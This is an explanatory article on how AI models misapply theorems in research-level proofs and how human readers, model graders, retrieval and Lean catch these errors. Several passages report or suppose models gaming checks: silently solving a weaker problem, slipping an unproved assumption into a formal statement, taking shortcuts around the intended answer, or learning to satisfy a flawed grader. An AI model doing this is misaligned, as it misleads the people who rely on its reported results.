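A reader can find one kind of error by restating the question. We must choose $W$ before we know $\pi$. Some attempts in First Proof's tests used a different $W$ for each $\pi$, which Nelson says is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Some of these attempts included a note that they solved only a weaker problem.

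The Gemini 2.5 Flash response that used the theorem of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika made a different error by treating the twist as if it made no difference. Evaluating $W$ at $g\,u_Q$ amounts to replacing $W$ with a translated function, and Nelson's proof treats the twisted integral as an ordinary one for that function. The theorem therefore covers the twisted integral, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee are a little too strict when they object that it covers only the untwisted case. But facts about the original $W$ need not be true of the translated function, which changes with the conductor of $\pi$.

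Rankin–Selberg theory suits the problem, so the error is theorem misapplication rather than framework hallucination. The fourth step of the procedure should still catch it. If we can delete $u_Q$ from an argument without affecting anything else, the argument can't answer Nelson's question.

### What the twist does when n = 1

The smallest case shows how much the twist matters. When $n=1$, the smaller group is just the nonzero numbers in $F$. Up to a constant, $V$ is a character, a function $\chi$ with $\chi(xy)=\chi(x)\chi(y)$. The twisted integral becomes

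$$\int w(y)\,\chi(y)\,\psi(-Qy)\,|y|^{s-1/2}\,d^\times y ,$$

where $w(y)$ is the value of $W$ at the diagonal matrix with entries $y$ and 1, and $\psi(-Qy)$ is a complex number of size 1. This last factor is the only trace of the twist.

Let $F$ be the 5-adic numbers. Choose $W$ so that $w(y)$ is 1 when $|y|=1$ and 0 otherwise, which removes the dependence on $s$. Suppose that on these $y$, $\chi$ depends only on the remainder after division by 5, with the value 1 for remainders 1 and 4 and −1 for remainders 2 and 3. We can then take $Q=1/5$, and the integral is an average over the four remainders:

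$$\frac14\sum_{y=1}^{4}\chi(y)\,e^{-2\pi i y/5}=\frac{2\cos72^\circ-2\cos144^\circ}{4}=\frac{\sqrt5}{4}\approx0.56 .$$

Without the twist, the average is $(1-1-1+1)/4=0$.

Choosing another $W$ wouldn't fix the untwisted version. Any fixed $W$ has a scale below which $w$ doesn't vary, and a character that varies on a finer scale averages to zero against $w$. So without the twist, no single $W$ works for every character, and the answer changes from yes to no. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined two Gemini responses, and both answered no. They don't say whether the first response reached its answer this way, but we would expect a solver who ignored the twist to answer no.

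Nelson's proof provides an independent check. It uses a functional equation of Godement and Jacquet and implies that the integral has size $|Q|^{n/2}$ times the volume of a certain group of matrices. Here $|Q|=5$ and the volume is 1/4, which gives $\sqrt5/4$ again.

Two other errors can be seen in the same small case. In its best attempt, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found a suitable $W$ and correctly reduced the problem to showing that one integral is nonzero. It then tried to choose $V$ so that the integrand would be constant wherever it was nonzero, but in our example the integrand takes four different values. To trace the mistake, Nelson looked for the first claim about where $V$ is nonzero that was stronger than the truth, and found it in a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which never holds.

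The argument in the second Gemini response relied on the poles of an L-function, the points $s$ where it becomes infinite. The Rankin–Selberg integral equals this L-function times another factor, and the argument depended on the assumption that this factor could never cancel the poles. But if $\chi$ is 1 everywhere, our $W$ gives an integral of 1 for every $s$, even when the L-function has poles.

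### An audit of eight proofs

These two responses are among the eight proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited. Besides fabricated citations, premise smuggling and silent problem reformulation, they identify a fourth category of error, which they call a local-to-global compatibility gap. In this category, a proof works in each small region but doesn't show that the pieces fit together.

The main example of such a gap comes from models' answers to Mohammed Abouzaid's question about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. Models smoothed it correctly near each corner and then joined the pieces. Abouzaid could tell that something was missing before he found the faulty line, because the proof contained no discussion of whether the separate choices were compatible. One version included the claim that the edges and corners have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which can't be literally true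 because every edge ends at a corner.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then used First Proof's own prompt to put three questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times each. One run failed because of a usage limit, which left eight proofs. None reached a fully correct answer. One person read the proofs by hand and found a premise in every one that the argument depended on but did not justify:

| Question and run | Unjustified premise | Did the phrase check find it? |
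|---|---|---|
| Hairer, 1 | The $\Phi^4$ measure is equivalent to the free field | Yes |
| Hairer, 2 | The renormalised cube of the field gives finite values | Yes |
| Hairer, 3 | Ordinary algebra is enough to handle the shifted field | No |
| Nelson, 1 | The twist makes no difference | No |
| Nelson, 2 | Nothing can cancel the poles of the L-function | Yes |
| Blumberg, 1 and 3 | Classical results carry over to a more general setting | No |
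| Blumberg, 2 | The main claim follows from a definition and a "standard argument" | Yes |

(Andrew Blumberg's question is from algebraic topology and asks for both a definition and a proof.)

The audit confirmed no fabricated citations, but its method could hardly have confirmed one. A program extracted 22 citations and searched for each in an online archive of papers. It accepted a citation if an author's surname matched a search result, or if at least half the words in the title did. It accepted 16 and left six unresolved. Some matches were wrong, including one that paired a real mathematics reference with a paper on gravitational waves. Among the citations for Blumberg's question, one gave a well-known mathematician the wrong initials, and another pointed to lecture notes that the audit didn't find. These could be transcription errors or inventions.

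### Why real theorems escaped the check

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tested an automatic check for smuggled premises. A program searched for phrases such as "fundamental result", "standard argument" and "clearly", then sent each matching sentence, with 300 characters of surrounding text, to a model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The grader was to confirm a problem only if the argument depended on a non-trivial claim with no proof or citation in that excerpt.

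The search flagged six sentences. The grader confirmed five, all correctly, and crashed on the sixth, which contained a harmless use of "well-known". The five confirmed sentences came from four of the eight proofs.

In the other four proofs, the model used a real result or technique in the wrong setting without any of the telltale phrases, so the grader never saw the sentence. Adding more phrases might not have helped, because the grader had instructions to clear a claim that came with a citation, and a misapplied theorem can be cited correctly. To see the error, the grader would have needed the theorem's hypotheses and the problem's conditions, which rarely fit into 300 characters.

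Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest, but haven't tested, a second check that compares the hypotheses of each named theorem with the problem. They say it would have caught three of the four misses. The remaining miss, the third response to Hairer's question, used a formula that has no name to look up.

Five correct flags out of five is weak evidence that the check is reliable. A check that was right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 tries. The grader also never rejected a flag, so the experiment doesn't show that the grader can tell a harmless phrase from a smuggled premise. Finding the problem in four proofs out of eight is consistent with a true detection rate from about 16% to 84%. Since all eight proofs were flawed, we also can't estimate how often the check would flag a sound proof.

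The hand reading is also limited because no second reader checked it. Its accounts of the twist and of the third response to Hairer's question are slightly off. The reader objected to the response's expansion of the shifted field, but Hairer's proof uses the same expansion after removing high frequencies. The response is wrong because it omits the extra renormalisation term.

Current systems are far stronger than the audited model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, but they still use unjustified premises. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil, an academic system, solved nine. *IMProofBench* (2025) is a benchmark of research-level proofs that now includes models from 2026. Its question writers classify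 the errors, and the most common kind is logical errors, which often involve unfounded assumptions or false implications. Claude Opus 4.6 made logical errors in 40% of its responses.

### How well do people spot wrong answers?

Studies of human readers mostly test whether they notice wrong answers in general, so they say little about misapplied theories. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. Each came with an answer and a brief explanation from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. The students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). (One sentence in the paper says that students were worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones, but these figures show the opposite.)

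Students who used AI more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.36. The score counts all four judgments, and most of the mistakes were rejections of correct answers, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent users were more likely to accept wrong answers. Deutsch and Oca nonetheless describe the lower scores as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations.

This was a fairly easy test of detection because the questions covered basic concepts from courses the students had taken, so they could work out their own answers and compare. The study doesn't classify the reasoning behind the two wrong answers, and neither involved a long derivation from an unsuitable theory. Deutsch and Oca also cite an earlier study of programming questions, in which participants missed the errors in ChatGPT's answers nearly 40% of the time.

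Familiarity with the theory seems to help. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) to give students feedback on their proofs. Students could usually tell that the feedback was wrong when the disputed step directly applied a theorem from class, but they were more likely to follow bad advice without such a cue. This suggests that people reading outside their field would be worse at spotting a misapplied theorem, although the students were judging feedback on their own work.

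Experts can miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even among the largest errors, they caught 55%. Rating a video is very different from checking a proof, so these numbers don't carry over to mathematics.

First Proof's second round used 30 expert referees, at least two per solution, who found several misused theorems. But nobody planted errors in the solutions, so we can't tell how many the referees missed. To measure that for framework hallucination, researchers could give specialists a mix of sound proofs and proofs that apply a real theory where it doesn't fit. Giving half of the specialists a checklist would show whether a procedure like this one helps.

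One proof answering Nelson's question looked right at first but was wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the first-round problems, with some feedback from experts. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's chief scientist initially gave six of the ten solutions a high chance of being correct. Six days after posting the solutions, OpenAI named only five as likely correct in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had thought its answer to Nelson's question was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading First Proof's official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't say what the mistake was, so we can't tell whether it involved the twist.

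## Can automatic checks catch or prevent it?

Expert review of AI-written proofs is slow. For First Proof's second round, paid graders spent two days at Harvard, and Lauren Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Automatic checks could take over much of this work. Language models used as graders catch some misapplied theorems, and a proof assistant rejects any misapplied theorem in a formal proof. None of the checks below can guarantee that an argument's premises match the original problem.

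### How good are model graders?

Kong and colleagues built VerifierBench to test how well models grade university-level proofs. It contains 888 model-written proofs. Experts read each one and marked the first fatal error and any smaller errors before it. The model being tested decides whether each proof is valid and explains its decision. Another model then compares the explanation with the experts' notes.

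The main score is called Balanced F1. If a grader scores $a$ on the valid proofs and $b$ on the invalid ones, then

$$\text{Balanced F1}=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of a grader's scores on valid proofs ($a$) and invalid proofs ($b$), so it is low whenever either score is low. The ordinary F1 score combines precision and recall. A grader that accepts every proof has $a=100$ and $b=0$, so its Balanced F1 is 0, even though its average is 50. The best grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 78.1 on valid proofs and 55.8 on invalid ones, for a Balanced F1 of 65.1.

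DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but a rejection earned full credit only if the explanation closely matched the experts' notes. A rejection for mostly wrong reasons still earned half credit, so the model's score of 55.8 isn't the percentage of invalid proofs in which it found the real error. Other models accepted far more invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rejected only 37.9%.

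When grading proofs at its "xhigh" setting, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid ones, and only one of these contained an error classed as theorem misapplication. The most common missed error, in 51 proofs, was an unjustified logical leap. Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the 888 proofs misapplied a theorem, so we can't calculate a detection rate for that error. Some misapplied theorems could also have been classed as other errors, such as logical leaps.

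A grader instructed to reject every unchecked hypothesis would probably also reject more sound proofs that omit routine steps. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. One such error is rejecting a sound stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

### Repeated checks and shared mistakes

Asking a grader to read a proof several times helps only if it doesn't miss the same error each time. Kong and colleagues tested this with a grader they had trained, accepting a proof only if the grader approved it on each of eight readings. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77% to 85%.

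If each reading had an independent 23% chance of missing an error, all eight would miss it with probability $0.23^8$, or about 8 in a million. In practice, 15% of the invalid proofs still passed, so the grader must have missed the same errors repeatedly.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), three open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters attempted 15 competition problems and checked one another's answers. None of the 90 cross-checks recovered a correct answer. Majority voting corrected no errors and replaced one correct answer with a wrong one.

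On one problem, all three models answered 196 instead of 756 after making the same invalid step. These numbers match a question from the 2018 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. It asks how many functions $f$ from $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ to itself satisfy

$$f(f(x))=f(f(f(x)))\quad\text{for every }x .$$

The answer is 756. The simpler equation $f(x)=f(f(x))$ has 196 solutions, so the models almost certainly removed one $f$ from each side. That step is valid only if $f$ is injective, meaning that it never sends two different numbers to the same value. For example, if $f$ sends 1 to 2 and every other number to 3, both sides of the original equation are always 3, but the simpler equation fails at $x=1$ because $f(1)=2$ and $f(f(1))=3$.

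One of the models, QwQ-32B, checked another's answer of 196 and approved it with a reported confidence of 0.73. The main weakness of model graders for framework hallucination is that a problem's wording may lead the grader to the same unsuitable theory as the model it is checking.

The study is too small to show how often this happens. The models could use only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and Rathva attributes 8 of the 11 errors analyzed to this limit. Rathva also describes the shared error inconsistently, saying that the three answers of 196 came from runs that finished normally but reporting only one wrong answer among all such runs.

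### Writing out every step

A grader is more likely to notice that a theorem's conditions aren't met if it has to write out each theorem and explain why it applies. *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a method that requires this. A longer version, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gives the details.

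An AI agent using GPT-5.4 splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out the full argument for each one. It sorts the facts that the step uses into three groups:

- facts from the proof itself, including the problem's assumptions;
- results from outside the proof;
- routine rules, such as arithmetic.

The agent must write the exact statement of each outside result it uses, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why the result applies. The instructions tell it to use only textbooks and papers directly connected to the problem. It also may not fix a step by replacing the original reasoning with a different argument.

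The agent marks a step as verified only when it has confirmed every outside result. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then review that judgment. All other steps stay open. The system accepts a proof only if every step is verified, and rejects it after five rounds without progress.

This should help with an argument like the one about the $\Phi^4$ measure. The claim that the measure is equivalent to the free field would go on the list of outside results, and the agent would need a source for it in three dimensions. The agent could still wrongly accept a source that covers only two dimensions.

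The test set consisted of 21 proofs for First Proof questions, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The table compares the step-by-step method with three simpler ones, with results averaged over three trials. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here running the same model as the step-by-step method.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Total correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
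| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-by-step elaboration | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full method classified the same number of proofs correctly as reading sentence by sentence. It rejected one more invalid proof but accepted one fewer valid proof. A difference of one invalid proof can't establish the ICML paper's suggestion that elaboration and control over outside sources are essential for finding subtle errors.

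The Aletheia response with the well-hidden error, which passed all three simpler methods, misapplies a theorem. Its proof uses a rule about covering spaces. If a space $X$ covers a space $Y$ twice, each piece of $Y$ has two copies in $X$. The Euler characteristic counts pieces with alternating signs, so for spaces with finitely many pieces, the Euler characteristic of $X$ is twice that of $Y$. For example, a sphere covers the projective plane twice, and their Euler characteristics are 2 and 1.

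We can't count infinitely many pieces this way, so mathematicians define the Euler characteristic through cohomology instead. The rule can then fail. For example, the infinite-dimensional versions of the sphere and the projective plane both have Euler characteristic 1 with rational coefficients. Aletheia's proof applied a version of the rule to infinite spaces as if it always held.

The step-by-step agent rejected this proof in all three trials. It also rejected a shortened version in nine runs out of ten, though its reasoning was poor. It objected that the rule contradicted facts established earlier in the proof, but a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach a contradiction. The agent's correct verdict therefore doesn't show that it had identified why the rule failed.

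The agent's strictness also led it to reject two valid proofs for First Proof's tenth question. Both proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix. The definition allows those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are nonzero for the matrices used here.

Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly with a much simpler method, a prompt asking it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. The longer version of the paper warns that Gemini may have seen First Proof material in training, which is plausible because the questions and solutions are public. We can't tell how much the elaborate procedure adds until someone repeats the comparison on new proofs.

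Even a perfect check of every step would miss a misinterpretation of the conclusion. According to Oppenheim, the derivation in Hsu's paper is correct but tests for the wrong property, so the agent could verify every step without finding the error.

### Finding the real theorem

Retrieval, which gives a model access to a collection of sources while it works, helps against fabricated theorems because a model that must produce the original source can't easily produce one that doesn't exist. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs on open problems, reports that a high percentage of citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had errors when no separate program checked them. The errors included invented theorems and real sources that didn't contain the claimed result.

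Reading the right source can also correct a false assumption. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether certain limits of elliptic surfaces, which are made up of a family of curves, must keep that structure. Without the search tool, the model wrongly answered that they must. With it, the model found papers on these limits and correctly explained that some lose the structure. This is a single question, so the improvement could partly be chance.

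But finding a real theorem doesn't show that it applies. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find theorems that do apply, using 200 gaps from published proofs where the original author had cited an outside result. The model was given the argument up to the gap, wrote one search query, opened at most one paper, and had to return a theorem that closed the gap. Any suitable theorem counted, even if the original author had cited a different one.

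A model grader checked whether the statement was in the source and whether it closed the gap. In a separate test, the models received the paper the author had cited, which was available for only 67 to 74 of the gaps.

| Model | Statement is in the source | Statement also closes the gap | Closes the gap when given the cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4 | 41.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
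| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 17.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Grok 4 returned a statement from a real source for 83 gaps, but only 7 of those statements closed the gap. A program that only checked citations would also have approved the other 76. The models usually failed even when they were given the right paper (last column), so poor searching isn't the only problem.

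Lyu and colleagues conclude that models don't check a theorem's assumptions carefully against the proof. For one gap in a proof, the reference theorem is about Steinberg groups of type $A_\ell$ over a polynomial ring and requires $\ell\ge4$ and a regular ring of coefficients. A model that finds this theorem still has to check that the groups and the ring in the proof meet those conditions.

However, the scores don't measure misapplication directly. A statement can fail to close a gap because its hypotheses don't hold, but also because its conclusion is too weak or it concerns something else. The grader also counted uncertain cases as failures. The models are no longer current, and a researcher would rarely stop after one search and one paper.

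Retrieval could even make misapplication worse. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* warns of "contextual misapplication", in which an agent finds a true theorem and uses it to justify a flawed step that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The genuine citation makes the step look more convincing. Retrieval can catch the error only if the next stage copies out every hypothesis of the theorem and compares it with the problem. The audit of eight Gemini proofs suggested the same comparison for its missed errors.

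### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant makes this comparison unavoidable. In Lean, using a theorem means supplying a proof of each of its hypotheses. The competition problem about functions gives a short example:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem remove_f {α : Type} (f : α → α)
    (h : ∀ x, f (f x) = f (f (f x)))
    (hf : Function.Injective f) :
    ∀ x, f x = f (f x) := by
  intro x
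  exact hf (h x)
```

The hypothesis `h` is the equation from the problem, and `hf` is the assumption that $f$ is injective. The last line uses `hf` to remove one $f$ from each side. If we delete `hf` from the statement, Lean reports an error on that line. No other proof will work either, because the statement is now false. The function that sends 1 to 2 and everything else to 3 is a counterexample.

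Dominated convergence works the same way. To use it in Lean, we have to supply a dominating function and prove that its integral is finite, which is impossible for the rectangles of height $n$.

Lean also catches fabricated theorems that a reader of an ordinary written proof might miss, because a Lean proof can't use a result that isn't in the library or proved in the file. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 Lean theorems from mathematical analysis. The two main causes of failure were incomplete proofs and the use of results that don't exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

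But formal proofs are hard to write. With eight attempts per problem, GPT-5.5 proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones. Newer systems can evidently do much more, since many of the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts come with Lean proofs.

Some subjects also lack the necessary definitions. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) collects 321 advanced problems but postpones formalising 23 of them because of gaps in Mathlib, including some definitions needed for Riemannian geometry. Anyone checking the $\Phi^4$ argument in Lean would first have to define the measure there, a substantial project in itself.

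### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. The theorem `remove_f` is true and correctly proved, but it doesn't help with the competition problem because the functions there need not be injective. A model could therefore avoid proving a condition by adding it to the formal statement as an assumption. Lean would accept the proof even though the translation now contained the false premise.

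Pu and colleagues guard against this by counting a proof only if the model leaves the given statement unchanged. This works in a benchmark where people wrote the statements, but in research the model may write both the statement and the proof. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) warns that a model's written proof and its formal version can both be wrong.

*StepProof* (2025) describes a method that translates and checks a proof sentence by sentence. The method can show which sentence fails, but a translated sentence can still pass the check when its meaning differs from the original.

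Conditions that mathematicians leave unstated are a common source of mismatches. One problem in MA-ProofBench is to prove that a closed convex set $C$ in a certain kind of space contains a point nearest to any given point. The written problem omits the condition that $C$ is non-empty because a reader would assume it, but the Lean statement has to include it, since an empty set contains no nearest point. To catch omissions, three experts translated each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it. Pu and colleagues cite recent studies that found flawed or unfaithful statements in earlier datasets.

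A formal statement can also be correct but too weak. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, give the example of minimising a quadratic function. In one dimension, the problem is to find the $x$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12ax^2-bx\quad(a>0),$$

and the answer is $x=b/a$. Suppose that the Lean statement says only that a minimising $x$ exists. A model can prove this from a general theorem about continuous functions without ever finding $b/a$. Yang and colleagues report that models frequently use such shortcuts. Their remedy is to make the model define its answer first, using only $a$ and $b$, and then prove that the answer is correct.

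Even a statement that looks right may mean something unexpected. Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero, so $1/0=0$ is a theorem in Lean. This convention simplifies formal proofs and doesn't make Lean inconsistent, but a reader unaware of it could misunderstand a result. Yuan and colleagues tested models on misleading Lean code that compiles. The models could often explain what the code meant, but were much worse at predicting whether Lean would accept it. The team therefore used Lean to check whether its statements compiled, and had another model and two experts check their meaning.

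### Assumptions about physical systems

In physics, a further gap separates the formal statement from the system it describes. Suppose that a Lean theorem assumes the equation

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac gL\,\theta$$

and concludes that the motion has period $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$. The theorem is true, and a proof of it would pass every check. It still gives the wrong period for a pendulum released at 150 degrees, because that pendulum doesn't obey the equation.

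We can move part of this gap into the mathematics by starting from the exact equation, with $\sin\theta$ in place of $\theta$. Lean would then reject any proof that treats the two as equal. To use the small-angle formula, we would have to prove a bound on its error, and at 150 degrees the bound would be too large to be useful. But Lean cannot check whether the real pendulum's rod is rigid enough and its friction small enough for the exact equation to describe it. A physicist still has to judge that from measurements.

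The same limit applies to the invented theory in the Hahn series case. A model could define "generalized scales" in Lean so that its classification theorem became true, and Lean would accept a file that contained only that theorem. A complete formal solution would also need a proof connecting generalized scales to the modules in the problem, and it would fail there because no such connection exists.

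### Does training on proof quality help?

Developers could reward models for good reasoning during training instead of checking finished proofs. How well this works depends largely on the quality of the grader that gives the rewards. Kong and colleagues trained a grader from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, using about 2,000 expert annotations in total by the final stage. They compared rewarding the grader only for its verdicts with also rewarding it for explanations that matched the experts'. The table gives results for the verdicts alone, on 94 proofs that the grader had not seen in training.

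| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Final version, with more data and eight readings | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding explanations raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 percentage points, or fewer than five proofs in this sample. Extra data and repeated readings together made a larger difference. The final grader is clearly better than the original at judging university-level proofs, but these results don't show how well it detects misapplied theorems.

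These results also don't show what would happen to a model trained to write proofs using this grader's rewards. Such a model might learn to check hypotheses. But the grader still accepted 15% of invalid proofs, so the model might also learn to write proofs like those.

A proof assistant gives a more reliable reward because it accepts only proofs that establish the formal statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older model, learned partly from this kind of feedback. On the problems collected by Yuan and colleagues, the base version solved 1.25%, a version trained on example proofs solved 9.06%, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 11.25%. Every counted proof passed Lean's checks, so these gains are real.

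But better scores on formal proofs don't show that a model has become better at choosing a theory. Yuan and colleagues also had experts rewrite 30 problems so that they looked different but required the same mathematics. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the rewritten versions, so their success depended partly on how the problem was presented. Yang and colleagues found that general models consistently did better on applied problems than models specialised in formal proof. They suggest that training on proofs made the specialised models worse at following instructions.

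None of these studies counted how often models used unsuitable theories before and after training, so there is no direct evidence that training on proof quality reduces framework hallucination. A model could improve its score just by finishing more proofs where it already used a suitable theory.
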